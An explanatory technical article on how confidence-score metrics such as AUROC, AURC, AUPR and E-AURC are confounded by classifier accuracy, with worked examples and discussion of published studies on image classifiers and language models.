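# Separating confidence-score quality from classifier accuracy in uncertainty evaluation

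## What is a confidence score judged on, and how does accuracy interfere?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photograph "ape" or "bear". Many classifiers also attach a confidence score to each prediction, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. People and other software can use the score to decide which predictions to trust. Researchers have proposed many ways of computing confidence scores, and they compare these methods using a small set of standard metrics. Most of these metrics are affected by both the quality of the score and the classifier's accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. A method can therefore rank higher because the classifier makes fewer, more, or different mistakes, even though the score is no better at identifying them. Most of the debate about this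 problem has been in image classification. Psychologists met the same problem when they measured how well people judge their own answers, and it has reappeared with language models.

For a neural network, the simplest confidence score requires no extra computation. The last step of most classification networks, the softmax function, turns the raw outputs into one positive number per class, and these numbers add up to one. The network predicts the class with the largest number, and that number, the maximum softmax probability, is also the confidence score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline, and it is still used as one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's network misclassified about 5% of the test images. The scores separated correct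 predictions from errors fairly well, since a random correct prediction scored higher than a random wrong one about 93% of the time. But they were misleading as probabilities, because the wrong predictions still had an average score of 80%.

To judge a confidence score, a researcher has to know which predictions were right. Whether a prediction is right, called its correctness label, depends on the classifier as well as the input. Given the same photograph of an ape, one classifier may get it right and another wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that changes the classifier's predictions also changes the labels used to grade its scores, and so creates its own test set.

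### Abstaining and stating a probability

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two uses of a confidence score. The first is deciding when to abstain. The system answers only when the score reaches a threshold set by an operator, and it passes other inputs to a person or a slower procedure. For example, software that marks regions on medical images can handle the common, easy areas and refer the unusual ones to a radiologist. The second use is estimating the probability that a prediction is correct. In autonomous driving, a human often cannot step in quickly enough, so the planning software needs the probability that the detector is right about a pedestrian.

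A confidence score used to decide when to abstain needs ranking quality, which means that correct predictions should score above wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. A score stated as a probability needs calibration, which means that the stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

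A score can be well calibrated without ordering predictions well, and vice versa. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and every prediction gets a score of 0.9, the score is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to withhold one prediction rather than another. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes this point about malware detectors. Conversely, halving every value of a well-ordered, well-calibrated score preserves the order but ruins the calibration.

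Researchers disagree about how much calibration matters when the goal is to abstain. Jaeger and colleagues argue that it is irrelevant for this purpose, because an operator can find a suitable threshold on held-out data ("withhold the lowest 20%") without reading the score as a probability. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS$_n$*, see a major flaw in any metric that ignores the scores' numerical values, because users find it hard to interpret a score that does not reflect the chance of being right. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) uses separate groups of metrics for ranking, calibration and abstention.

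### Ten predictions worked by hand

The usual metric for ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1.

To evaluate abstention, researchers vary the threshold and measure coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), the curve for a network on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, falls from a risk of about 29% at full coverage to about 6% when the network answers only the half of the inputs with the highest scores.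 The paper summarises the curve by the area under it, the AURC, computed as the average selective risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) calls the AURC the foremost metric for classifiers that can abstain.

A small example shows how the two metrics behave. Two classifiers each make ten predictions on the same inputs, with the same ten scores, but one gets eight right and the other gets six.

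| Predictions kept | Lowest score kept | 80% classifier: this prediction | Selective risk | 60% classifier: this prediction | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 0 | wrong | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.85 | wrong | 0.200 | right | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 0.167 | wrong | 0.333 |
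| 7 | 0.72 | right | 0.143 | right | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.65 | right | 0.125 | wrong | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 0.111 | right | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 0.200 | wrong | 0.400 |

The 80% classifier has eight correct and two wrong predictions, which makes 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong. Four correct predictions score above the error in fifth place, and all eight score above the error in last place, so its AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. The 60% classifier has 24 pairs. Its four errors, going down the column, have three, four, five and six correct predictions above them, so its AUROC is 18/24, also 0.75.

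AURC, the average of each risk column, is 0.095 for the 80% classifier and 0.218 for the 60% one. It more than doubles even though AUROC is the same for both. This is partly because the bottom row, where the system keeps every prediction, has a selective risk equal to the error rate. AURC also depends on where the errors fall, since Zhou and colleagues show that it is a weighted sum of the errors, with weights that depend only on rank. With ten predictions, an error at the top adds 0.293 and an error at the bottom adds 0.01.

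This is confounding in the statistical sense, because both the confidence score and the classifier's accuracy can change the metric, and the metric alone is not enough to determine which one did. Someone who saw only the values 0.095 and 0.218 might conclude that the 80% classifier has a much better confidence score, but both classifiers have the same ten scores, which rank the errors equally well by AUROC. Calibration also differs, because the scores average 0.79, which is close to the 80% classifier's accuracy but far too high for the other classifier.

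### The investment example

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the conflict with an extreme example of two imaginary stock-market models that predict whether a share will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction, right or wrong, a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

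An investor could make perfect decisions with model B by acting only on predictions scored 0.6. Model A offers far more opportunities, but each has a 5% risk of failure, with no indication of which will fail. The metrics differ in which model they rank higher, as follows.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
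| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Coverage if accuracy must exceed 95% | 0 | 40% | B |

Negative log-likelihood grows as the model puts less probability on the true class. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the class probabilities and the outcome. Calibration error averages the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. For model B that gap is 0.4 everywhere, because its correct predictions have confidence 0.6 when 1 would be accurate, and its wrong predictions have confidence 0.4 when 0 would be accurate.

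Galil and colleagues mistakenly report an AURC of 0.12 for model B. The model ranks all its correct predictions above its wrong ones, so selective risk is zero up to 40% coverage, and every prediction added after that is wrong. Geifman and colleagues show that the area for such a perfect ordering is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate. With r = 0.6, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.23. Model A is still ahead after the correction, by a wider margin.

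No score could bring model B's AURC below 0.23, the floor for a classifier with 40% accuracy. Model A's AURC of 0.05 is what a constant or random score yields at a 5% error rate, and a perfect score on the same predictions would have lowered it to about 0.001. Model A therefore gets a better AURC with a useless score than model B gets with a perfect one, entirely because model A is more accurate. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, make the general point that an AURC of 0.05 may come from an ideal score on one classifier and from a random score on another. By the formula above, an ideal score gives this value when the classifier errs on about 30% of its inputs. Corrected versions of AURC try to account for the floor set by accuracy.

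Model B's poor calibration is a different sort of defect, since a simple relabelling would cure it. Replace 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 0, and calibration error drops to zero while AUROC, AURC and accuracy stay where they were. (The maximum softmax probability could not take those values, because the largest of three class probabilities is never below one third. A separately computed score could.)

The example favours AUROC, but Galil and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric depends on the task. They contrast it with the case of a weather forecaster who has to give a forecast every day. Because the forecaster can't abstain, the ability to sort good forecasts from bad ones has no use, and calibration error or the Brier score would be a better guide.

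### One score at two levels of accuracy

Perfect and useless scores are rare, so a score between these extremes is more helpful for comparing metrics. In the two-level example, the score is either "high" or "low". It is high on 80% of the correct predictions and on 20% of the wrong ones. Two classifiers use this score, one with 90% accuracy and one with 60%.

| Out of 1,000 predictions | 90% accuracy | 60% accuracy |
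|---|---|---|
| Correct, high score | 720 | 480 |
| Correct, low score | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong, high score | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong, low score | 80 | 320 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. The correct prediction scores high and the wrong one low with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie, both high or both low, with probability 0.32, which adds 0.16 for a total of 0.80. The calculation depends only on how scores are distributed within each group, not on how many predictions are correct or wrong, so AUROC is 0.80 at both accuracies.

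An operator who keeps only the high-score predictions would still notice a large difference between the two classifiers. With the 90% classifier, the system answers 74% of inputs with a selective risk of 20/740, or 2.7%. With the 60% classifier, it answers 56% with a selective risk of 80/560, or 14.3%. Because so many predictions have tied scores, AURC needs a rule for ordering them. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk when ties are ordered randomly, which gives an AURC of about 0.037 for the 90% classifier and 0.21 for the 60% one.

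The example assumes that correct predictions have the same distribution of scores at both accuracies, and that wrong predictions do too. This may not hold for real classifiers. When a classifier changes, its new errors may be easier or harder to detect than the old ones, which also changes AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with three scoring methods that produce identical scores on pictures of apes and bears. One method lowers the classifier's accuracy, another changes which pictures it gets wrong without changing its accuracy, and the third leaves its predictions unchanged. Their AUROC values are very different, and the method that causes extra errors has the highest. AUROC therefore depends on which errors the classifier makes, not on the number of errors as such. Estienne and colleagues therefore argue that metrics computed on the confidence alone, including AUROC and calibration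 error, should not be used to compare systems unless the predictions are identical. They add that the literature widely ignores this rule.

### Three questions behind one comparison

Much of the disagreement about metrics eases once the purpose of a comparison is clear. A researcher may want to know which score is better for a given classifier, which classifier's score better separates its own errors from its correct predictions, or which whole system is better to deploy.

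When we compare confidence scores for a single classifier, its predictions are fixed, and so are its accuracy and the correctness labels. Accuracy therefore can't affect the comparison. Cattelan and Silva work in this setting with post-hoc scores, which they compute from a trained network's outputs without retraining it. The metrics mostly agree here on which score is better. Ding and colleagues prove that when accuracy is equal, one score has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can still rank the scores differently, because they weight the errors differently.

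Differences in accuracy confound the evaluation most when the goal is to find which classifier's score better separates its own errors from its correct predictions. Galil and colleagues compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers differed greatly in accuracy, so a better AURC could have come from fewer errors or from better ranking. Galil and colleagues therefore relied on AUROC and on the coverage available at a required accuracy. This kind of comparison is also the hardest to settle, because classifiers with different predictions have their scores judged on different sets of errors.

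Accuracy should count when the aim is to choose which whole system to deploy. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that such a system is meant to prevent silent failures, which are wrong predictions that pass the confidence threshold unnoticed. A system can have fewer silent failures if its classifier makes fewer errors or if its confidence score catches more of the errors that remain. They therefore require a metric to respond to both, and AUROC fails this requirement because it leaves out the classifier's performance. AURC's sensitivity to accuracy is a reason to use it for this purpose, even though it makes AURC unsuitable for comparing how well classifiers separate their errors from their correct predictions.

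Even then, the answer can depend on the penalty for abstaining. Estienne and colleagues build on a rule that Chow introduced in 1957, which assigns one penalty to an accepted error and another to an abstention. Suppose the penalty for an error by the stock-market models is 1. Model A answers everything and has an average penalty of 0.05 per share. Model B makes no accepted errors but abstains on 60% of shares, so its average penalty is 0.6 times the penalty for an abstention. Model B has the lower average penalty if the penalty for an abstention is less than one twelfth of the penalty for an error, and model A has the lower average penalty above that threshold.

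The conflict also occurs outside constructed cases. Estienne and colleagues tested language models on 455 trivia questions whose answers they had checked by hand. When Gemini 2.5 Flash stated its confidence as a number, the error rate was 5.9% and the AUROC was 0.74. When the probability of the generated text was used as the score, the error rate was 6.4% and the AUROC was 0.86. The second method got only about two more questions wrong, and its score ranked answers considerably better. But a researcher who reports error rate and AUROC separately still has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a better score.

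## Can extra mistakes make a confidence score look better?

Many methods for producing confidence scores also change the classifier's predictions, for instance by training the network with a different loss function or by averaging the outputs of several networks. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that these methods cannot be compared using AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Both metrics treat error detection as a classification problem, in which the labels record whether each prediction was correct. Each classifier therefore has its own error-detection problem, and values measured on different problems are not comparable.

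The difficulty can arise even with a single trained network. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. Averaging sometimes changes the predicted class, so confidence scores based on the averaged and ordinary outputs have different sets of errors to detect.

The objection does not apply when the labels are the same for every model. In out-of-domain detection, for example, the score has to separate inputs like the training data from other kinds of input. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) tests this with CIFAR-10 test images and pictures from an unrelated collection, LSUN. A single network reached an AUROC of 91.3%, and an ensemble, which averages the outputs of 100 networks, reached 94.5%. These figures can be compared because an LSUN picture counts as out-of-domain for both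 models. Ashukha and colleagues warn that the problem can return with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to make a model fail. Attackers tailor the changes to the model, so different models receive different inputs.

Switching to out-of-domain labels doesn't help someone who wants to detect errors, though, because those labels don't indicate whether the classifier was wrong. The argument also shows only that two AUROC values may measure different things. It doesn't estimate the size of the distortion, which might be negligible for two classifiers that disagree on a few inputs.

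### Turning correct predictions into errors

Ding and colleagues constructed an example to quantify the distortion. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet network on CIFAR-10, and it classified 9,530 of the 10,000 test images correctly. They then took the m correct predictions with the lowest confidence scores and supposed that the network had chosen a wrong class for each, leaving all the scores unchanged. The resulting imaginary network, DenseNet-m, matches the original except for these m additional errors.

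DenseNet-m is worse than the original by construction. Its confidence scores are unchanged, so both networks answer the same inputs at any given threshold, and DenseNet-m never gets more of them right. An operator therefore has no reason to choose it. The metrics, in percent, were as follows:

| Additional errors (m) | Accuracy | AUROC (higher is better) | AUPR (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
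|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

AUROC and AUPR both improve as the network gets worse. Twenty errors, or 0.2% of the test set, raise AUPR by nine points. Only AURC puts the four networks in the right order, so Ding and colleagues recommend it. They also warn that evaluating with AUROC and AUPR implicitly encourages researchers to lower a model's accuracy.

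Counting pairs explains the rise in AUROC. The original network has 9,530 correct and 470 wrong predictions, which make 4,479,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. An AUROC of 93.71% means that about 282,000 of these pairs are in the wrong order, with the error scoring higher. If the least confident correct prediction becomes an error, it forms new pairs with the 9,529 remaining correct predictions, all in the right order because those predictions have higher scores. Its 470 old pairs with the original errors disappear, including any in which the error scored higher. Galil and colleagues go through the same count in a reply to Ding and colleagues and point out that AUROC has to rise unless it was already perfect.

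With 300 such changes, there are 2,769,000 new pairs, all in the right order, and 141,000 old pairs disappear. The new pairs alone would lift AUROC from 93.71% to 96.1%. If every pair that disappeared had been in the wrong order, AUROC would reach 98.02%, and it could not go higher. (The published 98.08% is slightly above this limit, so the values for m = 0 and m = 300 cannot both be exact, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

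Extra mistakes make a confidence score look better only if those predictions already had low scores. In the example, the 300 new errors have low scores, and AUROC is 98%. If the 300 *most* confident correct predictions became errors instead, accuracy would again be 92.30%, but nearly all of the 2,769,000 new pairs would be in the wrong order, and AUROC would drop to about 57%. If the 300 were a random selection of the correct predictions, the new errors would have the same scores on average as the remaining correct predictions, and AUROC would be about 77%. The images, their scores and the loss of accuracy are the same in all three cases.

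### AUPR also depends on how common errors are

Researchers often report AUPR alongside AUROC because AUROC can look flattering when errors are rare. Wrongly flagging 5% of the original DenseNet's correct predictions as suspect looks minor on the ROC curve, but it produces about 477 false alarms, more than the 470 real errors.

To draw the precision-recall curve, a researcher flags the predictions with the lowest scores as suspected errors and varies how many to flag. Recall is the share of all errors that the flags catch. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that really are wrong. Write r for the classifier's error rate, t for the share of wrong predictions that get a flag, and f for the share of correct predictions that do. Then

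precision = r t / (r t + (1 − r) f).

The ROC curve plots t against f and does not involve r. Precision depends on t, f and r, and it rises with r even if t and f do not change.

The two-level example isolates this effect because the score is high on 80% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the accuracy. With the 90% classifier, flagging every low-score prediction catches 80 of the 100 errors but also flags 180 correct predictions, so precision is 80/260, or 0.31. With the 60% classifier, it catches 320 of the 400 errors and flags 120 correct predictions, so precision is 320/440, or 0.73. Catching the remaining fifth of the errors requires flagging everything, which lowers precision to the error rate. Average precision, a common way of computing AUPR, weights each precision by the recall gained. It is 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 0.27, for the 90% classifier and 0.8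 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.40, or about 0.66, for the 60% classifier.

| | 90% accuracy | 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPR, errors as the class to detect | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| The same for a random score | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The same for the worst possible ordering | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUPR, correct predictions as the class to detect | 0.96 | 0.81 |

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* notes that a random score has an AUPR equal to the error rate, so a higher value can come from better detection or from a less accurate classifier. The last row of the table shows that the effect reverses when correct predictions are the class to detect, because the more accurate classifier makes more of them. The example also shows that AUPR does not adjust for different base rates in the way a comparison between classifiers would need, although *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022),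 a thesis that uses both versions, describes it as adjusting for them.

The figures for the worst possible ordering come from a formula that Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) proved for detection problems in general, in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*. Even if every correct prediction is flagged before any error, precision cannot stay at zero, because eventually only errors are left to flag. The area under this worst curve is 1 + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) / r, where r is the error rate. Every score gets at least this much AUPR, however badly it ranks the errors. When the error rate rises from 1% to 50%, this minimum rises by about 0.3.

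Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the value that the worst ordering would get and rescaling, so that the worst ordering gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. They say that this reduces the effect of the base rate without eliminating it. In the two-level example it helps very little: the corrected values are about 0.23 and 0.56, even though the confidence score separates right from wrong predictions equally well in both classifiers. The correction fixes the two ends of the scale, but precision between them still depends on r.

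The formula for precision also shows why AUPR rose in DenseNet-m. The error rate rose from 4.7% to 7.7%. If the ROC curve had stayed the same, this could have raised AUPR from 43% to at most 56%. AUPR rose to 92%, so most of the increase came from where the new errors were in the confidence ranking. Ding and colleagues turned the least confident correct predictions into errors, which removed the false alarms at the bottom of the ranking, where a detector starts flagging predictions.

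Jaeger and colleagues observe a related pattern in ordinary training. AUPR with errors as the class to detect is typically highest at the start, when the classifier still makes many mistakes. A researcher who used this metric to decide when to stop training could end up with a barely trained network.

The effect also appears in fully trained networks. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* lists AUPR and error rates for single networks and for ensembles of 100, with the top class probability as the confidence score.

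| Data | Single network: error rate | AUPR | Ensemble: error rate | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 48.2% | 6.2% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4% | 69.8% | 26.3% | 67.2% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 41.8% | 77.9% | 36.6% | 76.5% |

Averaging 100 networks lowers AUPR on all three collections. On CIFAR-10 it falls by 4.3 points, but the lower error rate alone could reduce it by up to about seven points with the ROC curve unchanged, so the drop is no reason to conclude that the ensemble ranks its predictions worse. The ensemble does slightly better on both CIFAR collections by another metric in the same paper, which measures the benefit of withholding doubtful predictions relative to the benefit a perfect score would bring.

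AUPR still depends on the quality of the score. In the same experiments, another type of network, called Prior Networks, had an error rate of 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and an AUPR of 40.5%. Their AUPR was lower than the ensemble's despite their higher error rate, so the error rate cannot explain the difference in AUPR.

### Larger networks, fewer errors and lower AUPR

DenseNet-m is imaginary, but Ding and colleagues also trained real networks of different sizes. They reduced the depth of a DenseNet step by step from 100 layers to 10, and varied the width of WideResNets with 16 and 28 layers. They tested all the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. As the networks grew, AURC improved but AUPR fell, which would mean that the scores of larger networks are worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

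Ding and colleagues consider the AUPR result misleading because it leaves out how accurate the networks are before they withhold any predictions. Their explanation for the result is that a larger network makes fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors have high confidence. They suggest that these high-confidence errors tend to come from inputs that closely resemble another class or from inherent limits to what the network can learn, and that extra capacity does little to reduce them.

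If this is right, AUPR falls both because there are fewer errors, which lowers precision arithmetically, and because the remaining errors are harder for the score to separate from correct predictions. We can't use the improvement in AURC to determine how much each contributes, since AURC improves whenever accuracy does. The experiment shows that AUPR and AURC can disagree about a series of ordinary networks, with no artificial changes to their predictions, but it does not show whether the larger networks have better or worse confidence scores.

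### The reply from 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues reject the conclusion that Ding and colleagues draw from DenseNet-m, at least for AUROC. They think the construction is unrealistic because a network that changed its prediction would almost certainly change its confidence too. For the maximum softmax probability to stay the same, the network's raw outputs would have to shift in a very precise way. And if a separate model computes the score from the input and the prediction, a new prediction changes one of that model's inputs.

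This is a fair objection to the exact numbers, but it is weaker for the predictions that Ding and colleagues changed. Suppose a network correctly predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.48 and gives "dog" 0.46. A slight change in training could swap the two, making the prediction wrong but leaving the top probability at 0.48. Such near-ties are most likely among the least confident predictions. It is harder to believe that 300 predictions would go from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

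Galil and colleagues also argue that the increase in AUROC reflects a real improvement. If one keeps turning the least confident correct predictions into errors, eventually every correct prediction has a higher confidence score than every wrong one. The network then resembles model B in the investment example.

The altered network separates its own errors better, but a user gains nothing from this. If the user sets the confidence threshold just above the altered network's errors, both networks keep the same inputs and classify all of them correctly. They differ only on the withheld inputs, where the original network gets some right and the altered network gets all of them wrong. Knowing that every withheld prediction is wrong would be useful with two classes, because the user could reverse the prediction, but with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 it still leaves nine possibilities for each input.

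Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied. If AUROC favoured inaccurate classifiers in practice, the correlation should have been negative. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was 0.03. An earlier version of the study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), found the same value with 484 classifiers. The classifier with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate.

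A comparison of two of the 523 networks shows that a less accurate network can deserve its better AUROC. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM and has a better AURC, but it has the lowest AUROC of all 523. Its accuracy on the predictions it keeps never exceeds 95%, however many it withholds. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it withholds more than half of its predictions. For a user who needs accuracy above 95%, AUROC therefore ranks these two networks correctly.

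However, the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation was often strong within individual families of classifiers. Galil and colleagues also calculated it separately for 43 families, and in most of these the classifiers share an architecture and differ in size or other details. The correlation was positive in 24 families, negative in 18 and zero in one.

| Family | Classifiers | Correlation of AUROC with accuracy |
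|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| DenseNet | 6 | 0.43 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9 | 1.00 |

Some of these families are too small to support much of a conclusion. With four classifiers, for example, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in 24. But XCiT and ViT each have about thirty members, and their correlations are strong and opposite. The figure of 0.03 comes from pooling families in which AUROC rises with accuracy and families in which it falls. The more accurate of two XCiT networks will probably have the lower AUROC, whatever the correlation over the whole collection.

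Distillation, which means training a network to imitate another network's outputs, seems to affect the correlation between accuracy and AUROC. In XCiT, the correlation is −0.68 without distillation and 0.60 with it, and all six distilled families in the study have a positive correlation. The relationship therefore depends on the training method as well as the architecture, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed bias.

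A correlation alone cannot show whether accuracy distorts AUROC. A better training method could improve the score and also eliminate the easy errors, leaving harder ones. The first effect would raise AUROC and the second would lower it, so the correlation could be zero even if both effects were large. Similarly, the correlation of −0.96 for ResNeXt does not prove that the less accurate members look better only because of easy errors, since the more accurate ones may really have worse scores. Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing which predictions changed between the classifiers and what scores they had.

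Ding and colleagues show that AUROC can improve while a system gets worse for every possible user, so a higher AUROC doesn't prove that one system is better than another. They don't establish that this is common among real networks. Galil and colleagues find that AUROC doesn't generally favour less accurate ImageNet classifiers, and that preferring a less accurate one can be justified. But their results don't show whether easy errors explain the difference in AUROC between two particular classifiers, which is usually what a researcher proposing a new method needs to know.

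One common precaution is to report accuracy as well. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) does so on the grounds that an inaccurate classifier may produce errors that are easy to detect, and it looks for methods that do well on both metrics. That works when one method is ahead on both, but not when the metrics conflict. For example, DenseNet-m has an accuracy of 95.30% and an AUROC of 93.71% with no additional errors, compared with 92.30% and 98.08% with 300 additional errors. The first network is at least as good at every threshold, but a reader who saw only these figures might well find it hard to choose between them.

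## Can the effect of accuracy be subtracted from the risk-coverage curve?

AURC combines accuracy and ranking quality in a single number. If the confidence score is unrelated to correctness, withholding the low-score predictions removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion. Selective risk then stays on average at the classifier's error rate, r, at every coverage, so AURC is also r and depends only on accuracy.

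If the score puts every correct prediction above every wrong one, selective risk is zero until coverage reaches a. At any higher coverage c, the system keeps all the correct predictions plus a share c − a of errors, so its selective risk is (c − a)/c, or 1 − a/c. The area under this curve between a and 1 gives the formula already used in the investment example:

(1 − a) + a ln a = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

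For a classifier with 90% accuracy, AURC runs from 0.005 with a perfect confidence score to 0.100 with a random one. With 60% accuracy, it runs from 0.094 to 0.400, so the two ranges hardly overlap.

AURC also depends on the position of each error. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose errors differ in cost, shows that an error in place j of n adds (1/n)(1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n) to AURC, which is roughly ln(n/j)/n. On a test set of 10,000, an error in first place adds 0.00098, an error halfway down adds 0.00007, and an error in last place adds almost nothing. Correcting an error halfway down improves AURC by almost the same amount as swapping it with a correct prediction in last place.

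### The case for one joint number

Jaeger and colleagues favour AURC because it has a built-in weighting of accuracy and ranking quality. They contrast it with the version of AUPR that treats correct predictions as the class to detect. AUPR averages precision only over the steps at which a correct prediction joins the kept set, so errors ranked below the last correct prediction don't affect it. Those errors do affect AURC, which averages over every step.

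They also ask researchers to use the same network architecture and training procedure for every method in a comparison. Differences in accuracy then come from the confidence methods themselves, for example because one needs a different loss function, and it is fair to count the resulting errors against that method.

Ding and colleagues add that AURC extends to tasks where counting right and wrong answers is a poor measure. For software that outlines organs in medical images, risk can be one minus the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. Right-or-wrong scoring treats all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can then have the same AURC even though one makes much more serious errors, as long as the errors occupy the same places in the ranking.

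Galil and colleagues object that a metric that combines accuracy and ranking quality is a poor guide for someone trying to improve a confidence score. In the two-level example, improving either one can lower AURC by almost the same amount. At 80% accuracy, the example has an AURC of 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.80. Raising accuracy to 90% with the same score lowers AURC to 0.037 and leaves AUROC unchanged. Keeping accuracy at 80% but improving the score, so that it is high on 95% of correct and 5% of wrong predictions, lowers AURC to 0.036 and raises AUROC to 0.95.

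### Subtracting the perfect ordering

Geifman and colleagues introduced a correction in the same paper as AURC itself. They subtract the floor, which is the AURC of a perfect ordering of the same predictions, and call the remainder the excess AURC, or E-AURC:

E-AURC = AURC − (r + a ln a).

Their CIFAR-100 network has an error rate of about 29% and a floor of 0.048. The formula is an approximation because a real test set has a finite number of thresholds. With 10,000 images, the difference is negligible (0.04800 from the formula and 0.04802 from the exact sum). With ten predictions and 80% accuracy, the formula gives 0.021 and the exact sum gives 0.031, so computing the sum is better for small test sets.

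A perfect score now gets 0 at any accuracy. Ding and colleagues and Jaeger and colleagues both took this to mean that E-AURC leaves accuracy out altogether, and rejected it for that reason. Jaeger and colleagues describe it as a pure ranking metric, and Ding and colleagues write that it has the same problem as AUROC and AUPR. (The formula that Jaeger and colleagues print for E-AURC omits r and gives the logarithmic term with two different signs, so it should not be copied.)

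Galil and colleagues show that accuracy is still there. They take two classifiers that give every prediction the same confidence, so neither score has any ability to rank. AURC is r for such a score, and subtracting the floor leaves

r − (r + a ln a) = −a ln a.

Random confidence scores have an E-AURC of 0.18 at 80% accuracy and 0.32 at 20% accuracy. The more accurate classifier therefore gets a much better E-AURC, even though the scores are useless in both cases. The subtraction gives perfect scores the same E-AURC at every accuracy, but the value for random scores still depends on accuracy.

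Galil and colleagues conclude that E-AURC favours accurate classifiers, which is true over most of the accuracy range. However, the E-AURC of a useless score, −a ln a, peaks at 0.37 when accuracy is about 37% and falls again below that. A useless score on a classifier with 5% accuracy has an E-AURC of 0.15, which is better than the 0.18 at 80% accuracy. On a hard task with thousands of classes, the bias can therefore favour the less accurate classifier.

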